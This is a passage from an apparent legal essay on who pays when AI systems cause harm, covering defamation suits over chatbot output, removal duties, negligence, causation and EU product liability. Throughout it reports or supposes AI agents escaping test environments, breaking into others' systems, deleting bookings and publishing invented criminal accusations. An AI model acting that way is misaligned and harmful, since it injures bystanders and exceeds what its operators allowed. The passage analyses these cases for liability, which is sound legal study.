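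Later claimants have tried to show that a human knew by relying on their complaints to the company. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google over 22 statements that its AI allegedly made between August and October 2025, including false claims of sexual assault and a criminal record. Google's legal department received his letters on 31 July and 12 August, before any of those statements appeared. On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that the people who police the AI's output might have received the letters and done nothing.

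The ruling is modest, because Delaware requires only that a claim be possible at this stage, and Google had assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory. At trial Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence. Some of his allegations look weak because they rest on the AI's output about itself, which supposedly included an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against him and a statement that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck cannot claim that the system habitually fabricates and also rely on that output. Adams would not rule out, before seeing any evidence, that the system could understand its own programming. Chatbots usually have no access to records of what they told other users, so discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, will probably not support the user figure.

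The letters are a better foundation, but an editor who receives a complaint can correct the article, whereas a model composes a new answer each time. Knowing that it made one false claim is not the same as knowing that it will make another, so Starbuck's case is strongest on the claims the AI repeated. He lists four occasions in August 2025 when it said he was at the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. He had earlier sued Meta over a similar claim by its chatbot, and Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he dropped that case. The two sides had settled in August 2025, and he went on to advise Meta on AI bias.

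James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, has also relied on notice. He alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his amended complaint of 14 October says that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error" in 2025 but that false statements continued until late September 2026. At least one later Overview, on 15 June 2026, again said he was serving life without parole. Other statements were new, such as one calling him a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and Google can argue that it had no warning of that one. The complaint is also inconsistent about damages, demanding at least 2.5 million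 dollars in one place and apparently 250 million in another.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may have the strongest American case because it does not seem to be a public figure and can point to lost contracts. Google's AI Overviews stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company, but according to the complaint, none of the cited pages contained that claim. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* adds that Google's search box suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" when people typed the company's name. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract. The company estimates that it lost $24.7 million in 2024 and puts its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. In Post's terms, these losses fall on the property side of reputation, and they give the company figures to show a jury that an individual with hurt feelings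 lacks. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026).

American AI companies cannot expect much help from Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. *Can AI Libel You?*, by the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer for the Hoover Institution, explains why the law does not protect a company against claims over text its own AI generates. Section 230 would normally still protect a forum against claims over what somebody else's agent posts there.

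### Who published it?

In England the dispute is more about publication than fault. A claimant must show that the statement identified her, reached a third party and caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to her reputation. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025) adds that AI operators do not get the same protection as mere hosts of other people's content. But if nobody reviewed the statement, it is not obvious who published it.

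The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement on AI harm asked whether the maker of an AI was a "primary" publisher, who creates the material, or a "secondary" one, who only passes it on and has statutory protection. The final version, published in July 2026, instead asks whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) says a finding that they did is more likely if they reviewed the output by hand before it went out, or deliberately used the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* explains that the easiest case is a commercial publisher that generates content for its website, and the hardest is a developer that only licensed its model.

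The new test suits agents better, but because reviewing the output makes a person more likely to be a publisher, it gives operators who never check an argument that careful operators lack. The Taskforce's other factor limits this problem, because a business that sets up an agent to post for it cannot avoid being a publisher by not reviewing the posts. An operator who gave the agent some other job, such as winning bookings, falls between these two cases.

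Liability may be broader in Canada, where a defamation claimant does not have to prove carelessness or intent, and a person can be liable for aiding or assisting a publication. Reingold, Danaher and Burns (2026), in *When AI Speaks for Itself*, suggest that a court could find such assistance where someone gave the agent its role and objectives, or failed to build in safeguards against defamatory output. They cite the attack on a software maintainer as the kind of post that might make an operator liable. No Canadian court has yet decided a defamation claim of this sort.

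| Where the claimant sues | Fault needed for money | Fault needed for removal |
|---|---|---|
| US, public figure | Knowledge of falsity or reckless disregard | The same, and courts are reluctant to order removal before final judgment |
| US, private person | At least negligence | The same |
| England | None for the main publisher, but serious harm | None beyond what the claim itself requires; a court can order a website to remove the statement after judgment |
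| Canada | None | None, usually after judgment |
| Germany | At least negligence, and a serious injury for non-financial loss | None |

### Removal without fault

German law separates the two remedies most clearly. A person can demand that interference with her personality rights stop and not happen again, by analogy with a landowner's claim against someone who disturbs his land. She has to show that the interference was unlawful and that the defendant is responsible for it, but not that he was careless. After one violation, courts normally presume there will be another, and the defendant can usually rebut this only by signing a promise to pay a penalty if he repeats it.

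The regional court in Kiel applied this to an automated system in 2024. A business-information website wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets, because its software had assigned a notice to the wrong firm. The operator argued that no human had been involved. The court replied that the operator had deliberately chosen to publish through software and was responsible for what the software published.

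A Munich court reached a similar result against Google in a ruling that became public in June 2026. AI Overviews had linked two publishing companies to fraudulent schemes, and Google had not corrected the text after the companies sent a cease-and-desist letter, according to ASIS International (2026). The court held that an Overview is a new statement of Google's own, not a pointer to other people's pages. It noted that the cited sources did not support the claims. It also rejected the argument that users know to check AI answers, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI Generated Search Results*. Breaking the injunction could cost Google up to 285,000 dollars. *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reports that Google will appeal.

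In the Georgia case *Walters*, a warning that AI makes mistakes helped OpenAI show that a reader should not have believed the output and that the company had not been careless. In Munich, the disclaimer did not help Google, and whether Google had been careful was not at issue. The publishers did not have to show what anyone at Google knew, though their letter makes the company look worse.

An individual in Europe can also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to require whoever controls the processing of her data to correct inaccurate data and, in certain cases, to erase it. Neither claim depends on fault. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, but that exemption does not cover a post that anyone on the internet can read. She can also claim compensation for distress, however minor, but the controller is not liable if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. The Taskforce's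 statement leaves out data protection, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, so it understates what a victim in Britain can ask for.

Correcting a model is harder than correcting a post. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of murdering his children. By then the chatbot could search the web and no longer gave that answer, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. An operator can delete an agent's post about the café owner but may still be unable to promise that the same model will never invent the conviction again.

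### Intimate images, Grok and Denmark

The United States requires platforms to remove one kind of content regardless of fault: intimate images published without consent. Under the Take It Down Act, platforms have 48 hours after a valid notice to remove the image, and they must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Since May 2026, a victim or someone acting for her can invoke this duty with a signed notice that identifies the image and states that she did not consent to its publication. She does not have to know who made the image or whether anyone intended to make it. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty, and the Act gives her no right to sue a platform that ignores her notice. Civil-liberties groups objected that platforms would remove lawful material to be safe, since the Act gives the person who posted it no procedure for contesting the removal.

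Removing images after publication is too slow when a tool can make millions of them. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes a report estimating that Grok, the AI tool from Elon Musk's xAI, generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days after X added an image-editing feature, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. In January 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and the European Commission both opened investigations into X.

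Minnesota's legislature voted 197 to 1 for a civil statute against AI products that generate nudified images. xAI sued five days before the law took effect on 1 August 2026. A federal court refused to suspend the law on 31 July and again on 4 September, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to challenge it. These rulings decided only whether Minnesota could enforce the law while the case continued. Users asked for Grok's images, so the images are not quite an example of harm without a human author. But a duty on the supplier applies even if those users can't be found, and it could also apply when an agent requests an image on its own initiative.

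Denmark's likeness legislation, which the government proposed in 2025 as an amendment to the Copyright Act, covers more than sexual images. It would let any person object to the publication of a realistic digital imitation of her appearance or voice, and the protection would last for 50 years after death. Parody and satire would remain lawful. Publishing the imitation without consent would be enough to violate the right, so a victim would not have to show that it damaged her reputation or that its publisher meant harm. She would have to rely on the ordinary Danish rules to get money, and those generally require fault.

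### Should dignity have its own fault rule?

In *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*, Soyer and Tettenborn (2023) propose that English law impose strict liability when AI kills or injures someone, but a modified fault rule for injuries to reputation, privacy and dignity. They argue that bodily injury is more likely to be catastrophic and less likely to be insured, and that the general law has never imposed an overall duty to spare people distress. They also rely on data protection law, which compensates people for culpable breaches, not simply because information reached the wrong hands.

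When an autonomous agent libels someone, its operator may have chosen reputable software, set it a lawful task and had no reason to expect a libel. The victim then can find no careless human, and she gets no compensation for an accusation that a human author would have had to pay heavily for. To address this, Soyer and Tettenborn propose that courts ask whether the decision would have been negligent if a person had made it in comparable circumstances. If so, the business that used or supplied the AI pays, even if nobody there did anything wrong.

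This largely answers the objection. A person who accuses a café owner of a crime without a source is careless, so the operator of an agent that invents a conviction would be liable. If the agent had repeated a mistake from a normally reliable newspaper, the operator would probably not be liable, just as a careful human would not. The rule is therefore close to strict liability for fabrications.

Soyer and Tettenborn's proposal excludes purely private uses, which they expected to be rare. That was reasonable in 2023, but ordinary people now run agents that can post in public, and a hobbyist's agent can injure a victim just as badly. The proposal would also add little for libel in England, where a publisher is already liable without negligence. It would help more with harms that defamation does not cover, such as their example of a job applicant who loses out because an AI system malfunctioned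 and passed on wrong information about her.

In the United States, the rule would have to satisfy the constitutional requirement of fault. A defender could cite *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld a newspaper's liability for a reporter's knowing falsehoods although his employer had not known of them. If a company can be liable for an employee's state of mind, a legislature might be able to make it liable for its software's carelessness. But the reporter knew he was writing falsehoods, whereas an agent's "negligence" under this proposal is judged by comparison with a hypothetical person, so courts may decide that the rule imposes liability without fault.

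### The café owner's dignity claims

Suppose the rival café ran the agent and its manager never saw the post. In England, a false claim of a criminal conviction could well do serious harm to someone who depends on local trade. She would have difficulty proving publication, because the manager deployed the agent to win bookings, not to make statements about people. If he had given it access to the café's social media accounts to advertise, she could argue that he authorised its posts in general and is therefore responsible for this one.

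In the United States she would probably count as a private person, so she would need to prove negligence. Giving an agent the power to post unreviewed statements about a competitor may itself be careless, and it has been harder to call the result unforeseeable since an agent publicly attacked the software maintainer in February 2026. If the manager leaves the post up after she writes to him, her evidence is much stronger. She could then seek presumed damages, which would help because she may be unable to show which customers left because of the accusation and which left because their bookings had vanished.

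The harm from the fake image is harder to value. *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 2* (Cofone, 2025) suggests that courts price privacy injuries by what they already award for similar harm to dignity or for emotional distress. Cofone notes that in privacy cases against states, the European Court of Human Rights has awarded damages for non-financial harm in roughly two-thirds of the cases where it found a violation, with an average of about 16,000 euros a person. That would exceed the café's 12,000 euros in lost income, but intrusion by a state is only loosely comparable to one fake picture, and an award against a small business could be much lower.

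If she lives in Germany, she can ask for a preliminary injunction against both the false claim and the picture, often within weeks, without proving that the manager was careless. To get compensation, she must prove carelessness and persuade the court that the injury was serious enough to justify money. In the United States, the Take It Down Act doesn't cover a picture that only shows her in handcuffs, so she has to rely on the platform's own rules or sue the person who ran the agent.

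## Can a negligence claim reach harm that nobody chose?

In property and defamation claims, the victim usually has to show what somebody knew or intended. A negligence claim does not require this, so a defendant can be liable for harm he never intended. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that he breached it, and that the breach caused her harm. The harm must also be sufficiently foreseeable and of a kind the law compensates.

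In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that negligence suits AI well. An AI system has no intentions for a court to look for, so they think the law should hold the people who design and use it to an objective standard of reasonable care. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), most scholars of AI liability want a stricter rule. He defends negligence, with some changes, and points out that it is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. His main worry about stricter rules is that developers would have to pay for every harm their general-purpose models cause but could not charge everyone who benefits, so they might withhold useful capabilities.

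The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce also gave negligence the leading role in its final Legal Statement. It expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in an AI supply chain, but found "no conceptual reason" why negligence could not apply to claims between strangers. Burges Salmon notes that the statement leaves out intellectual property, competition law and public authorities' use of AI, among other subjects. The statement does not bind any court, and the Law Gazette reports that no English court appears to have applied negligence to an AI failure yet.

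### Who has to take care

When an agent injures somebody or breaks something, duty is often the easiest element of a negligence claim to establish. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care in managing their property. English courts reason from decided cases, and the closest one to an escaped agent may be *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). Seven young offenders escaped from an island at night while the officers in charge of them were in bed, then took one yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the owner of the damaged yacht a duty of care, although the boys had acted on their own initiative.

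Lord Diplock limited that duty to people with property near the island. An agent with an internet connection has no such geographical limit, so a laboratory might owe a duty to almost anyone with a server. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* points out that English courts are reluctant to recognise a duty to an indeterminate class.

Victims will find it harder to establish a duty further up the supply chain. In the Taskforce's example, the maker of a tool that reads medical scans may owe patients a duty if it should have known that radiologists would miss the tool's errors. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could not foresee. It might if it had created a "source of danger", but the Taskforce expects such cases to be rare. It compares the developer to a knife maker, who knows that criminals will use some of the knives. A&O Shearman doubt the comparison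 because a misused model can do far more damage than a knife. The comparison also doesn't fit an agent that leaves its test environment without being told to, because no criminal is using it.

The Taskforce suggests that an application developer who sends updates to fix risks is more likely to have assumed a duty of care. This seems to penalise responsible developers, but A&O Shearman think it gives them little incentive to neglect updates, because an unfixed fault makes an accident, and therefore a claim, more likely.

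### How much care is enough

The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour while the man who should have been aboard was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). An owner who skips a precaution is careless if B is less than P times L.

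Suppose a laboratory could monitor its test agents around the clock for 2 million dollars a year. Without monitoring, there is a 10 per cent chance each year that an agent will escape and cause losses of 50 million dollars, which is an expected loss of 5 million a year. That is more than monitoring costs, so a laboratory that does not monitor its agents is negligent. Only the probability changes in the table.

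| Yearly chance of escape | Expected yearly loss | Is it negligent to skip monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.5 million | No |
| 4% | $2 million | Break-even |
| 10% | $5 million | Yes |
| 20% | $10 million | Yes |

Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of an escape. A harbour insurer could count loose barges, but a new model has almost no record, and the previous model's record may be a poor guide. Suppose one expert testifies that the chance is 1 per cent and another that it is 10. If the jury trusts them equally, the average is 5.5 per cent and the expected loss is 2.75 million dollars, so the laboratory was negligent. If the jury gives the lower estimate three times as much weight, the average falls to 3.25 per cent and the expected loss to about 1.6 million, so the laboratory was not negligent on the same evidence.

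The calculation also assumes that monitoring always works. Even at a 10 per cent risk, monitoring that caught only a third of escapes would save about 1.7 million of the expected 5 million, so a laboratory could reasonably decline to pay 2 million for it.

A laboratory that measures how likely its models are to cause harm may produce evidence for people who later sue it. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious flaw in tort liability, because society relies on frontier developers to find and disclose the risks of their own models. A court can treat a failure to test as careless in itself, which reduces the advantage of not knowing the risks. But it is less able to make companies publish what they find, and Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators need to oversee this work before harm happens.

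### Inferring carelessness from the event

A victim rarely knows what precautions a laboratory took. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. The court did not require him to show how it fell, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) sees a role for similar inferences in AI cases that lack direct evidence of fault. Her example in the Axios article, a self-driving car that runs a red light, is an easy case because everybody knows that a careful driver would stop.

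The inference of negligence is weaker when an agent misbehaves in a new way, because that can also happen to careful people. Suppose half of all laboratories are careless, and careless laboratories lose control of an agent in 10 per cent of years. If careful laboratories lose control in only 2 per cent of years, five out of six losses of control happen at careless ones, and a jury can fairly infer negligence. If careful laboratories lose control in 8 per cent of years, the figure is five out of nine, which is only slightly better than chance.

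Ramakrishnan would let juries infer negligence when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, or that clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety. The victim would then need no other evidence of breach, though the developer could still show what precautions it had taken. Under a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan expects that most victims of egregious behaviour could eventually find evidence of negligence anyway, but he worries that the cost of finding it reduces what they can settle for and may stop them from suing at all. If the loss is 12,000 euros, one expert witness could cost much of that amount.

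### Would care have prevented the harm?

A careless defendant is liable only for harm that the carelessness caused. When an agent did the harm, the question is usually whether a missing safeguard would have prevented it. The Taskforce suggests that experts could test this by running simulations with different guardrails. Suppose an agent breaks into a booking system in 30 of 100 runs without a safeguard and in 10 of 100 runs with it. The safeguard would have prevented about two-thirds of the break-ins, so the claimant has probably proved causation. If the agent still breaks in 18 times with the safeguard, it would have prevented only 40 per cent of them. The claimant would then normally lose, even though leaving out the safeguard raised the risk by two-thirds.

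Such a test is possible only if someone kept the model, its instructions and its logs. A&O Shearman report that if the defendant failed to keep them, an English court may draw inferences in the claimant's favour or treat her evidence more generously.

English law sometimes relaxes the usual rule that a claimant must prove the harm would not have happened but for the breach. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and nobody could prove scientifically whose asbestos had caused their cancer. The House of Lords held that materially increasing the risk was enough. Courts have not applied that rule outside personal injury. The Taskforce's final statement adds the principle of material contribution to damage, which covers cases where several people's breaches each contributed to one harm but none was necessary or sufficient by itself. According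 to Mishcon de Reya, the Supreme Court recently endorsed this as a general principle. It might help a victim whose loss resulted from a developer's weak safeguards, an operator's loose permissions and a booking platform's poor security, but she would still have to prove that each failure contributed.

The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, is less confident than the Taskforce. Its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, said in response to the draft in March 2026 that "it needs to be easier to legally prove what caused AI harm", the Law Gazette reported. The society welcomed the final statement in July, but Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain* reports that it still saw uncertainty where harm occurs without evidence of negligence. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, replied that the causation gap is more theoretical than real, because courts found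 a way to deal with causation in the asbestos cases.

Lavy may be right about what a court would decide, but somebody has to bring the case first. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, in *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), warned that uncertainty about causation makes these claims a large risk for law firms, so injured people will struggle to find a lawyer. The objection is stronger for small losses, because even a certain win would hardly pay for the work.

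The European Commission tried to solve this problem with the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in 2022. A claimant would have had to prove that the defendant breached a duty of care, and that the AI's output, or its failure to produce one, caused her damage. If the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would then have presumed that it did. The defendant could have rebutted this presumption, for example with a simulation in which the missing safeguard usually failed. The presumption would therefore have helped claimants most where nobody could run such a test. The court would generally not have presumed the breach itself, so a victim with no evidence of one would have gained little.

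Vos (2026) explains in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* that the Commission has since withdrawn the proposal and that the EU is relying on its new Product Liability Directive instead. Vos chairs the Taskforce and is one of the most senior judges in England.

### Foreseeability and California's AB 316

Even when a breach caused the harm, the defendant can argue that the result was unforeseeable or that an independent event broke the chain of causation. If the harm involved an autonomous agent, the defendant can argue that the agent acted by itself. Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. It told a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the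 airline to pay 812 Canadian dollars. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), describes this case and reports finding no defendant who had succeeded with such a defence.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The ban, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, has been in force since January 2026 and covers users of AI as well as developers. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected to an earlier version, fearing that it would exclude any evidence about how the AI behaved. The final text protects the evidence they were worried about, which concerns causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

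In California, a developer can therefore no longer argue that its agent's independent choice ends the developer's responsibility. English law has no such statute, and the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers feared that a court might treat behaviour a system had learned as a new intervening act, leaving injured people with nobody to sue. The Taskforce thinks this unlikely because it expects developers and deployers to be liable for autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does in autonomous mode.

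The exception for unforeseeable acts lets developers keep much of the old argument. A Californian developer cannot argue that the AI acted autonomously, but it can argue, using the same logs and witnesses, that no reasonable developer would have expected an AI to do this. AB 316 removes a defence that had not worked for anybody, but the victim must still answer that argument and prove that somebody was careless, which are the harder parts of her case.

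The result may then depend on how broadly the court describes the event. Lior distinguishes misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals other than the ones people gave it, from misuse and malfunction. Experts often warn about misalignment, but nobody can predict what form it will take. She argues that foreseeing the general type of harm should be enough, because AI companies know about the problem and sell their systems anyway.

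*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) gives this some support in Britain. Post Office workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and an eight-year-old boy knocked one in and was burned in the explosion. The Post Office was liable because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Lior goes much further, citing the thought experiment of an AI that destroys the world to make paperclips as evidence that catastrophe is foreseeable. If courts described risks that broadly, the foreseeability requirement would exclude almost no harm.

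It might be more useful to describe the risk as an agent with a hacking task breaking into a computer outside its test. Ramakrishnan treats the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face as the first known case of a misaligned model escaping from a frontier company and causing trouble outside it. Foreseeability is an issue in the lawsuits against OpenAI over its escaped agents, but a laboratory whose agent escapes now will find it much harder to claim surprise.

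### Why lost money is often not enough

Courts usually compensate people for financial loss that follows from damage to their own property, but not for purely economic loss. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), a contractor carelessly cut the power cable to an English steel factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but not the £1,767 it would have earned by processing more metal during the power cut. American courts had taken a similar position in *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927). A dry dock damaged a ship's propeller, and the company that had hired the ship could not recover for losing the use of it because the ship belonged to somebody else.

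Courts limit negligence claims for purely financial loss mainly because there could be too many claimants. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender relied on an accounting firm's careless audit of a company. Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to hold the accountants liable in negligence, fearing "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The concern applies at least as strongly to software, since a fault at a large cloud provider could interrupt a million businesses in an afternoon. Courts make exceptions for special relationships, such as when a professional invites someone to rely on their advice, but an escaped agent and its victim have no relationship.

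This rule also weakens the incentive the Hand formula should create. Suppose the law compensates only 10 million of the 50 million dollars that an escape would cost. At a 10 per cent risk, the laboratory's expected liability is 1 million a year, so it saves money by skipping monitoring that costs 2 million, even though skipping it is negligent under the formula.

Ramakrishnan thinks the economic loss rule produces absurd results when AI agents do wrong. Suppose a famous stock trader's parrot escapes and makes plausible remarks about the market, and a listener loses money by following them. The trader owes the listener nothing, and under existing doctrine a negligent developer likewise owes nothing to a customer defrauded by its AI sales agent. A general duty to prevent economic loss would be far too broad, so he proposes a narrower duty on developers to take care not to release agents that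 do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them.

One of his arguments for this duty is that AI companies have promised governments to guard against such behaviour. He admits this is not an ordinary estoppel argument, which would hold a company to its promise because the victim had relied on it. His comparison with privacy law is more persuasive. Courts created the privacy torts because existing categories no longer matched what people thought was wrong, and they could do the same here, though so far this is only a proposal.

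### The café owner's negligence claims

If the agent had escaped from a laboratory (case A), the café owner's best argument on duty is that a company running hacking tests must take care to contain them. To prove breach, she needs the laboratory's records, and she could ask the court to order their disclosure. If the records show that staff ignored alerts or gave the agent open internet access for no good reason, she doesn't need the Hand formula to prove breach. If they show that extensive precautions failed, she may lose, even though it seems strange that a café should bear the cost of a laboratory's experiment.

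Her claim for the 12,000 euros in lost income, like her trespass claim, depends on whose computer held the bookings. If it was hers, she could argue that the lost income followed from property damage, though courts may not accept that deleting data is physical damage. American insurance cases have gone both ways on a similar question. If she rented the booking system, she is in much the same position as the company that hired the ship in *Robins*. A court that adopted Ramakrishnan's proposed duty could compensate her either way, because a person who broke into a competitor's system and deleted its bookings would have committed a crime.

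If the rival café's manager ran the agent (case B), the evidence of carelessness may be simpler. He told an agent to win bookings from a particular competitor and could have required it to ask before logging in to anyone else's system. If checking those requests took 300 euros' worth of his time a year, the precaution would be worthwhile whenever the yearly chance of a 12,000-euro intrusion was above 2.5 per cent. He cannot know that chance, but a court is more likely to ask what a sensible manager would have done, and would probably expect some limit on the agent's access. His lawyer would reply that he bought a reputable product and followed its instructions. The product's developer has more money to pay damages, but the claimant would have to show that it should have foreseen this kind of intrusion and failed to guard against it.

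If she had left the booking system's default password unchanged, an English court could reduce her damages for contributory negligence, perhaps by a quarter, to 9,000 euros. The Taskforce says this defence can reduce liability but never eliminate it. A few American states still refuse any compensation to a claimant whose own carelessness contributed to the harm.

Negligence adds little to her claim over the false conviction. Ramakrishnan notes that some courts have considered a general duty to avoid careless injury to reputation, but they tend to reject negligence claims that duplicate defamation, as hers would.

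## When is an AI agent a defective product?

A negligence claimant needs evidence of what people at the laboratory did. In product liability, she has to prove that what they supplied was defective and that the defect caused her harm. American courts began to move toward this approach after *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), in which a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. The majority let her rely on an inference that the bottler had been careless. Justice Roger Traynor thought the bottler should pay even if it had been careful, because it could insure against such accidents and spread the cost through its prices. California adopted his view in 1963, and most other states followed.

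### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability sorts defects by where the fault lies.

| Defect | What the claimant must prove | Does the maker's care matter? | Possible example in an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The item departed from its intended design | No | A corrupted copy of the model |
| Design | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without it the product is not reasonably safe | In effect, yes | Nothing makes the agent ask before it logs in to a stranger's system |
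| Warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without them the product is not reasonably safe | In effect, yes | Nobody tells users that the agent may use passwords it finds |

Only the first row describes strict liability in the full sense. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that the design test closely resembles negligence, because both depend on what would have been reasonable. The claimant usually has to name the design the developer should have used. Herbosch's candidates include different training data, an interface that makes supervision easier, and a product without AI.

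Suppose an agent carries out 10 million tasks a month and breaks into somebody's system once in every million, causing a loss of 12,000 euros each time, or 120,000 euros a month. The claimant's expert proposes making the agent ask before it logs in anywhere new. If this check interrupts 2 per cent of tasks for 30 seconds each, and users' time is worth 30 euros an hour, it costs 50,000 euros a month and looks like a reasonable alternative. A cruder check that interrupts 10 per cent of tasks costs 250,000 euros a month, and the developer can defend leaving it out. The cruder check might also prevent fewer break-ins, because users stop reading prompts when they see too many.

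Some states require less of the claimant. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), the Florida Supreme Court refused to require proof of an alternative design and kept the older consumer expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. California allows claims based on either consumer expectations or a comparison of risks and benefits. For the second kind, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps claimants who cannot see inside a model. Consumer expectations are a weaker basis for a claim, since few people have settled expectations of an agent and, as Herbosch notes, developers can lower them with warnings.

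Warnings are a problem for strangers because the maker has to warn only the person who uses the product. A developer that told the rival café's manager that its agent sometimes takes unexpected steps may have done enough, even though the owner next door never saw the notice. Under the restatement's commentary, however, a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design.

### The new European directive

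The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, but a substantial change can bring them under the new rules, including a change made by a software update or by an AI system's continued learning.

Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on the customer's laptop or in the cloud. The victim can sue the agent's developer, and if the developer built the agent on another firm's defective model, she can sue that firm too. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, or, if there is neither, the firm that stored and shipped the product. A distributor is liable if it cannot name any of these within a month of her asking. Each liable firm owes her the whole sum, and no contract term can exclude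 her claim. A business that only uses an agent is not liable under the directive unless it has substantially modified the agent.

Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that the victim need not show that the producer acted unreasonably. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer is also responsible for defects that arise later from its updates or from its failure to supply a safety update.

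If an agent asked to tidy a family's laptop deletes ten years of photographs, the family must first present enough evidence to make their claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose its relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

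The last presumption will probably help claimants more in countries with a high standard of proof. Herbosch mentions legal systems that demand a probability approaching 90 per cent, where having to show only that something is "likely" makes a claimant's task meaningfully easier. In Ireland, where a civil claimant already wins on the balance of probabilities, the presumption may add little.

Developers keep the development-risk defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product was supplied or while the manufacturer still controlled it. An English case under the 1985 rules, *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), suggests that the defence will not help developers much when agents misbehave. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when no test could identify an infected bag. The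 judge rejected the defence because doctors knew that some bags were infected. Developers similarly know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, even if they can't tell which run will go wrong. Member states may also exclude the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg have long done.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software that is developed and supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, but someone harmed by a hobbyist's free agent may have nobody to hold liable.

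The directive's list of damage is short:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health;
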